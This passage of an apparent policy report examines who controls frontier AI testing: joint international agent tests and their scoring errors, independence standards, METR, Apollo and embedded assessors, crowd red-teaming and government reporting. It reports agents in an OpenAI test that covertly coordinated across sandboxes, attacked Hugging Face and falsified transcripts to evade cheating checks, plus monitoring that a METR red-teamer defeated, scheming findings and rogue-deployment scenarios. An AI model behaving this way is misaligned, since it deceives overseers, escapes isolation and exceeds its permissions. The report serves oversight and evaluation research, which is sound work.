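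Kenya did more in the agent test. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents received tasks and simulated tools, such as tools for reading files or sending money. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but contained a hidden instruction to steal data, or were vague enough that a careless agent might send private information to the wrong person. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks and their tools, covering subjects such as phishing and impersonation. This let Kenya include risks that mattered to it in an international test, but Singapore ran the tasks and decided how to score them.

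Australia had more control because it ran models in both 2025 tests and could check some of the results itself. Four institutes that did not lead the agent test made substantial contributions to its design: Australia, France, South Korea and Kenya. Of these, only Kenya had no record of running a model.

Adan and colleagues conclude that national income cannot fully explain who runs the models. That seems right. Canada is a rich country, yet there is no record of it running a model in any of the tests, and it contributed less to their design than Kenya did. Income may still matter, since eight of the nine high-income members ran models at least once. But Kenya is the only member that is not a high-income country, and one country is too few to show whether income matters. If two of the ten members were picked at random not to run models, Kenya would be one of them a fifth of the time.

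### Where automated scoring failed

Control over scoring matters because the scores can be wrong. In the agent test, two language models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and so did human annotators who knew the language. Seah and colleagues found that one model disagreed with the annotators in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most risk categories.

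The scorers were usually too lenient. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account. The scorers treated the request as harmless, though people recognised it as malicious. Sometimes an agent began a malicious task, then stopped to ask a question. Some scorers passed this, but people counted it as unsafe because the agent had already done part of the harm.

Errors of this size could reverse a conclusion. Human annotators judged that the weaker of the two agents behaved safely in about 23 per cent of tasks. If a scorer disagreed with them on 40 tasks out of 100, and was too lenient each time, the measured safety rate would be 63 per cent, and a government might approve the agent on that basis. The published safety rates avoid this problem because they rely on the human judgements, but a cheaper version of the test without annotators would be exposed to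 it.

Adan and colleagues point out that the scoring worked worst for languages whose speakers had little control over it. The Network tested Hindi and Telugu but has no Indian member, and Kenya had no control over the scoring instructions. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this caused the errors, and there are other likely explanations. The developer of one of the scorers had said that the model supported only English. Authority over a test also does not guarantee good scoring in one's own language. In the earlier language test, the automated scorer disagreed with people most often on Japanese, at 18.9 per cent, even though Japan had co-led that part of the test.

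Authority makes it easier to fix a bad scorer, as France's part in the agent test shows. Under the original instructions, the scorer had to decide whether a task was malicious before judging the agent, although the testers already knew the answer. French staff wrote new instructions that left out this step and added a question about whether the agent's tools had failed, then tried them in a full run on a model they hosted themselves. Kenya's annotators could see when a scorer had misjudged an answer in Kiswahili, but the reports do not record any way for them to change the instructions and run the test again.

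A joint test should therefore have native speakers check the automated scores in each language before anyone relies on them. They should check more answers where disagreement is high, and be able to get the scoring changed. Human judgements also need some caution, because annotators sometimes disagreed about whether the same behaviour was harmful. Mistakes in translating the tools caused some agents to fail. Each agent also attempted the 156 tasks only once per language, so a difference of two percentage points could come from three tasks.

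### Minimum conditions for an independent test

Evaluators have tried to write down what an outside tester needs. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard and checklist called AEF-1 in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Adan and colleagues summarise its conditions for independent evaluation:

- Enough technical access, which means at least open-ended queries to the model and ideally a view of its internals.
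- Enough computing to explore, change a test and run it again.
- Enough time for a thorough assessment.
- Analytic autonomy, so that the evaluator decides what to examine, which methods to use and how to present the results.

Exploratory testing depends on access to computing. Kenya could read the agents' records after Singapore had run the tasks, but it could not follow up anything odd in them without running the agents again.

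SecureBio, which tests models' biological skills and helped write the standard, explains how it applies these conditions. It asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters, and says in its public report if it had too little access to judge a risk. Some companies pay the costs of its tests, but payment never depends on the results. Developers see the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential information, but they cannot have a finding removed just for being unfavourable. If SecureBio withholds something, it tells readers whether the omission affects its conclusions.

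AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that this part is full of gaps. One clause requires that the "system provider", the company whose system is under test, had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. A competitor could control the evaluator without breaching that clause, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake the competitor held. The clause also does not cover control by another evaluator, so in a joint test an institute could satisfy it while a partner government made all the important decisions. The conditions on access and autonomy would be more likely to reveal that problem.

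Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. This is a serious problem for evaluators who depend on company credits, because they may have to ask for more from a company they have just criticised. That can affect what they write even if nobody threatens them. A foundation grant would remove that pressure, though the evaluator might then worry about displeasing the foundation.

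Eight of the African projects involved an African evaluator to whom AEF-1 could apply, and none documented all of AEF-1's minimum conditions. Adan and colleagues add that few academic evaluations anywhere would do so, which makes this a weak criticism of the African teams. Their stronger objection is that organisations that already had models, computing and staff wrote most of the standard, and that it is designed to assess evaluators who already have access. A small country can use AEF-1 to show what it lacks, but the standard obliges no one to supply it. The same is true of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside developers.

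### Can small states afford more control?

Small countries generally cannot afford to build their own tests and have to share one, whoever controls it. AISI needed five months and outside help to build Zero Energy, and a country with a handful of testers could not do the same for hacking, biology and fraud. AISI reports that even the Network's members concluded that evaluators have limited money, people and time and have to set priorities. By joining the agent test, Kenya got a translated set of tasks, a scoring system and experience of working with larger institutes, probably for much less than building all this alone would have cost.

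Rerunning a test can be far cheaper than building it. Suppose Kenya ran its ten fraud tasks on GLM-5.2, with a million tokens for each attempt. At the price AISI used, trying every task once would cost less than $5, and trying every task a hundred times would cost about $460. Kenya would also need an engineer and people to check the answers, but its institute already has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. No public record shows that the institute has dedicated computing, but it could rent enough for a test of this size.

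Adan and colleagues want countries to keep pooling their work. They propose that joint tests give each participant direct access to the models and computing, and let it lead the work on at least one type of harm, including how to score it. They want access to last several years on written terms, and participants to be free to publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped create. By these measures, Kenya's position in the agent test was mixed. It contributed tasks and its staff were co-authors, but it did not lead a part of the test, and the reports mention no right to rerun it.

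Some of these conditions would have drawbacks. If every country scored its own tasks in its own way, nobody could compare results between languages, which was one purpose of the agent test. The participants could keep a common score for comparison and add their own, much as France tried its own scoring instructions alongside the main test. Sharing access would be harder for tests of dangerous skills. A developer may reasonably refuse to give ten institutes a model without safeguards, particularly after the accidents of July 2026, and a small institute may not have the secure equipment to hold one. But neither problem would stop the Network from letting Kenya keep its fraud tasks and run them on an open model.

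Britain is well placed to offer such terms. It led parts of all three tests and became the Network's coordinator in December 2025. In a press release that month from the science department, DSIT (2025), AISI's interim director promised to support partners in developing "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI".

### Did anyone choose these roles?

Adan and colleagues themselves raise another possible reply, which is that Canada, and perhaps Kenya, may have agreed to specialise. Institutes often divide work by what each does best, and a Kenyan team is an obvious choice to judge answers in Kiswahili. If Singapore already had a working platform, the other members would have wasted effort by each building their own.

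Other members' roles support this explanation. Japan ran its own tests in the language exercise but only translated, annotated and analysed in the agent test five months later, when it presumably could still run a model. The American institute ran models in the pilot, commented on the hacking analysis in the next test and did not take part in the last one. A missing record therefore does not prove that an institute lacked the ability. Canada has also led other Network work, writing a paper on what evaluators should disclose while AISI's counterparts in Singapore and France wrote on other subjects.

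Japan and the United States had each shown at least once that they could run a joint test, whereas Kenya had not. A country can also accept a small role because nobody offers it a larger one, and the published reports would not show whether it had preferred that role. They may also leave out some of what Kenya did, since reports tend to describe the leaders' work most fully. Adan and colleagues spoke informally with people from several of the African projects to check their reading, but did not use those conversations as evidence. They plan to interview participants about how the institutes settled their roles.

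Those interviews should cover what happened after the tests as well as who chose what. Kenya's limited role in 2025 did it little harm if it can now run its fraud tasks on a new model and publish the results without asking Singapore. Otherwise, it will have to wait for another joint test to learn how that model handles fraud in Kiswahili, even if it was happy with the original division of work.

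## Non-profit and academic testers

Private groups were testing frontier models before any government had an institute to do it. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which Beth Barnes founded on her own in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she wanted a neutral third party to develop the tests and felt she could argue for safety more effectively from outside a company.

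METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. Its first tests for developers were limited. After examining early versions of GPT-4, the team said it could not reliably judge the released model without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* repeats METR's description of this early work as "informal".

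### METR's staff and money

METR had 20 employees in early 2024 and has since grown to about 35, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* It has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, more than twice what AISI or the American centre can pay. METR competes with developers for the same people, as Barnes explained in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, and a lack of funds used to limit its hiring. More recently, she said the problem was a shortage of talent, not money. METR is not bound by government pay scales, so its difficulty hiring suggests that very few people can do this work.

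METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. That is seven times the American centre's annual appropriation, although donors may pay it over several years. The full amount would cover 35 people at the top advertised salary for about four years, before any other costs.

METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) explains that the grant would help it test how well models act as autonomous agents, while the research institute RAND worked on misuse. METR now also lists Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and AISI among its donors, and earns a little from advising the EU's AI Office, so two of the government testers described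 earlier help fund it.

Developers give METR free use of their models. During its investigation at OpenAI, METR used about $400,000 worth in six days. It could have paid this, since it had just raised more than 100 times as much. But OpenAI also let the researchers send far more text per minute than usual and switched off filters that had blocked their analysis. METR probably could not have obtained these exceptions with money alone, so paying for its usage would not make it independent of the companies it tests.

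METR's personal ties to the industry also draw criticism. Some of its staff used to work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and several donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that David Sacks, the investor and Trump adviser, publicly questioned METR's links to people connected with Anthropic. These links are a good reason for other testers to check METR's work, though they do not show that METR softened a finding.

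### What METR studies

METR does several kinds of work:

- It measures what agents can do. It found that agents' time horizons, the lengths of task they can complete, had doubled about every seven months over six years.
- It tests models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026.
- It reviews parts of the risk reports that Anthropic writes about its own models.
- It attacks the systems that developers use to monitor their agents.
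- It investigates incidents in which agents misbehave.

METR's broadest study so far covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public version, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

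METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. That conclusion partly depends on how well the companies watch their own agents, so a test of one model before release could not have supported it.

For part of the study, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, acting as a misbehaving agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the software could not see the researcher's private notes, whereas it can read much of a model's reasoning. The software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had seen the notes, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), so current models would find the same attacks very hard to carry out.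 That October, METR and the research group Redwood Research published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, which also found new weaknesses.

### Apollo Research and Transluce

Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people who control it. In December 2024 it reported that several of the six frontier models it tested could scheme when strongly pushed towards a goal. *Scheming research* lists Apollo's contributions to developers' system cards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo compared the model's deception and sabotage with those of other recent OpenAI models. It also offers a monitoring product, Watcher.

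Transluce is a non-profit that builds and uses tools for studying AI. Its software Docent helps people search and analyse agents' transcripts. Like METR, it investigates incidents.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to obtain a hidden string of text. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did next.

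The agents should have been isolated from one another, but they all fetched software from the same store. Some agents with impossible tasks noticed traces of others there and began leaving messages by creating folders with long names. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden string for any task. They expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject an answer they had not obtained through the intended flaw, so they did not just submit the string. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not built that check, and the agents could have cheated successfully right away. Instead, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the scoring worked.

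Some agents also found a way to falsify their own transcripts by running one command while the transcript showed another. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators checked contained such a substitution. All the cases they found were small experiments, but they are a concern for every tester who relies on transcripts to catch cheating, because a more capable agent might falsify the parts that matter.

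Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research. OpenAI first offered them two days. They agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour.

The researchers returned twice, for two days each time, and their account changed as they saw more data. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, chosen by a broader search for agents that had used the message board. They then learned that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that had helped organise hundreds of others.

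The researchers could read very little of this material themselves. A million-token transcript contains roughly 750,000 words, and many of the transcripts were several times longer. Even if all 1,300 had been only a million tokens long, one person reading eight hours a day would need more than 20 years to finish them. The researchers therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the transcripts, although about 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the same model.

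GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

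### What the investigation could not settle

An unreleased OpenAI model accounted for about 95 per cent of the attackers, and the investigators could not query it. OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read the agents' stated reasons but could not test them. With access to the model, they might have given some agents a possible task and others an impossible one, or told some plainly that nobody would check how they got the answer. If only the agents with impossible tasks had looked for one another, that would have been good evidence that those tasks caused the trouble.

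Some of the gaps came from the agreed scope, which excluded how the behaviour arose during training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The scope also excluded events after 13 July, although agents later compromised OpenAI's own systems. More time would not have closed these gaps unless OpenAI had also agreed to widen the scope.

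With more time, the researchers could have checked more of GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries by hand. If OpenAI had allowed it, they could also have had another company's model examine the same transcripts and looked at where the two models disagreed. This would have reduced the risk of relying on a model that was involved in the attack.

OpenAI used its right of redaction to limit the report to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and to remove some details about how it had trained and used the unreleased model. The researchers state that, apart from the redactions they disclose, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust them on this, but the statement is useful because the researchers could not have honestly signed it if OpenAI had quietly cut a major finding.

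Some readers thought these terms made the word "independent" misleading. In the comments under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the discussion site LessWrong, one argued that METR's access to future incidents depends entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. METR's researchers partly concede this. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but the report's facts seem more trustworthy than its tone.

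METR had already proposed a more systematic approach, which The Decoder describes in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Companies would log such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators as a first step in a plan to slow AI progress. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same that day.

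By 15 October, six METR employees had desks, computers and internal accounts at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that their access roughly matches that of the company's own risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague.

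OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Its findings, without a company veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, and METR can dispute them publicly |
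| Apollo at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would detect it | Two reports. OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Its own report, subject to confidential redactions and possible delay |
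| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Its assessment, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Lessons and findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The Anthropic agreement gives the assessor more freedom, particularly over what it examines, but the missing information about model design could matter. In its study of the four companies, METR used such information to judge whether the strongest models could do long chains of reasoning without writing them down. If they could, monitors that read the written reasoning might miss a plan. Anthropic worries about leaks because METR also works with its competitors, but says it will generally try to share these details when there is a strong enough reason, after internal approval.

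Apollo's agreement with OpenAI contains an unusual rule about conversations with staff. If an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitor for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if the logs confirm it or OpenAI formally attests to it. Otherwise Apollo must leave the claim out, though it can say that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing rumors, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true account out of a report if no other record of the event exists.

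Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions its staff will work under. Both statements help readers judge the findings in the eventual reports against what the assessors could see.

OpenAI's critics think the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had offered. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team and chooses which staff the team can speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A month earlier, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews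 with staff.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that they cannot read the company's internal chat. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's investigation, ostensibly for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now hesitate to speak frankly to an assessor.

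These are first agreements, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow them with a second assessment in early 2027 with broader access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the programme partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord. If later agreements loosen the rules on interviews and scope, that will suggest that some of the caution was due to inexperience.

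### A few insiders or many outsiders

Developers could give deep access to a few evaluators or shallower access to many. Some work requires deep access. Nobody could have tested Anthropic's monitoring software from a public account, and the simulated audits described earlier suggest that extra data cannot always replace access to a model's internals. Secrets are also easier to protect when fewer evaluators hold them, because each one is another target for attackers. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to its account for public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

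However, a small group of testers soon runs out of people. The six METR employees embedded at Anthropic make up about a sixth of METR's staff. If four more developers asked for teams of the same size, METR would have about five people left for everything else. The teams could not easily help each other either, because Anthropic does not let METR's other staff see the embedded team's work, even those working with Anthropic on other projects.

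Developers also choose who gets access to their models. A company can pick rigorous evaluators, as OpenAI seems to have done, and still avoid those who would ask different questions. Evaluators who know one another and have similar training may miss the same problems. More testers would help, especially if they spoke other languages or knew how a hospital or a court works.

Anthropic is trying to combine the two approaches with three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier answer a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. METR is in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first, reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic says it may move SecureBio up later. The first tier protects the public only weakly, because a company could block the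 report that readers most need. It seems acceptable as a trial, provided good evaluators can move up quickly.

Universities have also gained some access to usage data. Groups at Stanford and Oxford, together with METR, studied about 250,000 conversations that people had with Claude in April and May 2026. They chose their own questions and used an Anthropic tool designed to protect users' privacy. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* says this was probably the first time outsiders had run public independent studies on an AI company's usage data. Such studies can show how people use a model, which laboratory tests cannot, but the company's tool limits what researchers can see.

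### Testing with an ordinary account

Most university researchers and rights groups have no special agreement, so they pay for an account or apply for credits and test the same product as everyone else. In 2023, for instance, the German rights group AlgorithmWatch and a partner organisation asked Microsoft's Bing Chat about elections in Switzerland and two German states. About a third of the answers contained factual errors. An ordinary account was the right tool for this test because the finished product's behaviour matters more to voters than that of a version without safeguards.

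Such accounts are less suitable for testing safeguards, because developers' terms usually forbid attempts to get around the safeguards. A researcher who tries to obtain dangerous advice looks much like a criminal doing the same, and the company may suspend the account. In late 2023 the image-generation company Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was showing that its model could reproduce scenes from copyrighted films. He had to pay for new accounts to continue.

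American researchers may also face legal claims. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorised access to computers, and copyright law forbids bypassing some technical protections. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a company from suing. The policy also may not cover studies of racial bias or errors about elections, which are not clearly security flaws.

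In 2024, researchers asked for an exemption from the copyright rule to study bias and other faults in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress, who decides such requests, refused, largely because the obstacles came from companies' control over their own services rather than from the rule. So losing an account is probably a more immediate worry for most testers than a lawsuit, though even a weak lawsuit could ruin a small group.

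In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and report flaws responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for doing so (a technical safe harbour). To stop companies from favouring friendly researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggested having an independent body, such as a university network, approve applicants, or giving suspended researchers a fair appeal.

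Developers can reply that attackers would pose as researchers. Approving testers in advance partly addresses this concern, but it also excludes people without the backing of a well-known institution. Judging testers by their conduct would be fairer to them. A company could check whether a tester limited any harm, avoided other users' data and reported the flaw before publishing it. It would still have to watch for users who falsely claim to be doing research.

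A 2025 follow-up paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a standard report for flaws and a shared system for sending it to every affected company. The shared system would save time because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. Neither proposal would give researchers access to unreleased models, computing power or model internals. They would mainly help people who already test public products and fear the consequences.

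### Red teaming with a crowd

In August 2023, more than 2,200 people tried to make chatbots misbehave at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The White House supported the event, and eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, supplied models. Each person had 50 minutes to attempt challenges such as extracting a hidden credit card number or getting a model to state a falsehood about politics.

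They produced more than 17,000 conversations, about 15 per cent of which succeeded. Many of the successful attempts looked like ordinary use, such as asking for a story or stating a false premise and letting the model build on it. An expert red team might overlook such simple approaches, and an ordinary user could try them without meaning any harm.

The 15 per cent figure comes from people who were trying to cause failures, so it is not a failure rate for normal use. It also cannot be used to rank the models, because participants chose their own targets and differed in skill. Fifty minutes was too short for long tests, such as running an agent for 40 hours, or for working out why a model had failed. Organisers also would not want a crowd to probe for instructions that could actually help someone make a biological weapon.

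Later events have tested agents. The 2025 competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan drew about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and roughly 3.4 per cent of the attacks worked. Participants could spend much longer on the problem than at DEF CON, and prizes gave skilled attackers a reason to take part. The many successful attacks showed that none of the agents was reliably safe. As at DEF CON, though, the success rate is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would encounter problems.

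Both events depended on models the developers had agreed to supply. A public event is most useful for finding unexpected ways to break a model, particularly in languages and subjects its developer knows poorly. Specialists then need to test which faults matter and how often they occur.

### Who gave them the job?

METR has no mandate from voters or from law to judge whether a company's AI is safe. Its president, Chris Painter, says it is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", but the public has no way to dismiss him. Donors and developers have more practical influence, because donors can stop giving and developers can end METR's access to their models. Officials who relied on METR's judgement instead of their own would be handing a public decision to a private group.

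METR's lack of a public mandate matters less when it only publishes evidence. A non-profit doesn't need a mandate to report a flaw in a monitoring system, just as a newspaper doesn't need one to report that a bridge is unsafe. Ministers can ignore the report or ask AISI to check it. The lack of a mandate becomes more serious if a non-profit helps decide which models a company may release, or if governments start to require its approval. The law should then set the evaluator's duties, its conflict-of-interest rules and a way to appeal.

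Private testers can also keep working when a government loses interest. In October 2024, NIST took part in a public red-teaming exercise that identified 139 ways to make AI systems misbehave, but the government never published the results, according to WIRED. By August 2026, the American centre had lost its directors and stopped publishing reports. METR, still led by its founder, published its incident investigation that month, a test of Opus 5.5 in September and two reviews of Anthropic's risk report that autumn. METR says it also assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October.

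Private testers are not guaranteed to last, since donors change their minds too. METR's $71 million and its many donors give it some protection. A university team that depends on one grant or a batch of free credits is much less secure. Even METR could lose its place at Anthropic if the company declined to renew the arrangement, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand access by law.

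## From test results to public understanding

A published test result does little good until somebody reads it, understands it and has some reason to believe it. Public understanding of a frontier model means that the people who make decisions about it, check claims about it or live with its effects have roughly accurate beliefs about what it can do, and about how sure the testers are. These people need different things from a tester:

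- Officials need an answer to a particular question before they have to decide. They can see secret material, and they often act on a short briefing.
- Specialists, such as university researchers and rival testing firms, need the methods, the exact version of the model and the margin of error, so that they can look for mistakes.
- Citizens need a plain account of what a finding means for them, from somebody they have reason to trust. Most will probably get it from a journalist.

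A tester can inform one of these groups well without informing the others. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, suits specialists. CAISI gives the version and settings of the model it ran and a margin of error for each score. It acknowledges that its scores on one software test tend to be lower than other testers', probably because the prompts, tools and token budgets differ. It also states that it used the developer's prompt for the mathematics tests, and that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

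Most citizens would struggle with the same document. On the scale of its main chart, a 400-point gap means ten times the odds of solving a task. Few readers will work out that if one model solves half of a set of tasks, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one and solves about 91 per cent. The findings on safeguards are also easy to misreport. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build an attack on a software flaw. Two newspapers could each report one of these findings accurately and give their readers opposite impressions.

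Secret testing has a different weakness. The results of the centre's tests on DeepSeek-R1 stayed inside the government for months. Some officials may have learned a good deal, but nobody outside could check the work or learn from it during that time.

### AISI's report for everyone

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to reach all three groups at once with its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report was AISI's first public account of the trends it had seen in two years of testing more than 30 models. It includes a short summary, a glossary and an appendix on the report's limits.

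| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Success on software tasks that take a person an hour or more | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on a model released six months later |

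The headline self-replication figures leave out a lot. They cover 11 of AISI's 20 tasks, all of them simplified versions of steps a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Models did best at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled with the later ones. A citizen who remembered only "60 per cent" could easily believe that chatbots were already escaping. AISI says in its summary that it has seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves without being told to, but the other details are in the chapter on loss of control.

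AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. It does not name the models or companies behind these results. A hospital choosing a chatbot would want to know which systems were easy to jailbreak, and outside specialists cannot check a score without knowing which model received it.

AISI says it wanted to show trends, not compare developers. It may have had other reasons, since naming the weakest model would help criminals choose it, and AISI depends on developers' goodwill for early access. But AISI has since named models in several reports, apparently without losing that goodwill. In July 2026 it published rates of attempted cheating, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest, and OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release in August. One case doesn't prove naming models is harmless, but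 it suggests AISI could have been bolder in 2025.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives several reasons for publishing the report: to improve public understanding, inform government policy, build trust, highlight AISI's "world-leading" work and give the public "visible proof" of Britain's commitment to responsible AI. These aims can conflict, because a report may inform readers well and still leave them more worried about AI or less impressed by the government. The factsheet lists planned uses for the report, such as guiding work with developers and foreign governments, but sets no measure of whether public understanding has improved.

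Readers also need updates. AISI reported in December that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. It warned that it might be underestimating models because it had not given them as much computing power as they could use. Its later work, described above, found that the trend for recent models was about 60 per cent steeper with a larger token budget. Readers who know only the December figure would now expect slower progress than AISI does. AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions.

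### How the American centre went quiet

Until June 2026, the American centre published assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office.

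By the following week, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, adds that the centre kept testing models internally and working with other agencies. White House officials were also responsible for the removal in May of the announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI.

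Officials had reason to worry about security, because models such as Mythos could carry out cyberattacks. But the halt was also part of a dispute over who should do the testing. Some officials told the Journal that the order assigned work the centre was already doing to a new group, and they saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control. OpenAI sided with the centre and asked for it to have more resources and responsibilities.

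Members of Congress from both parties objected. Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, on 30 June, earlier than the August date ABC News gives for the lawmakers' questions. He accepted that the NSA should help protect the country from dangerous models, but asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that other researchers build on the centre's findings, and that its work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

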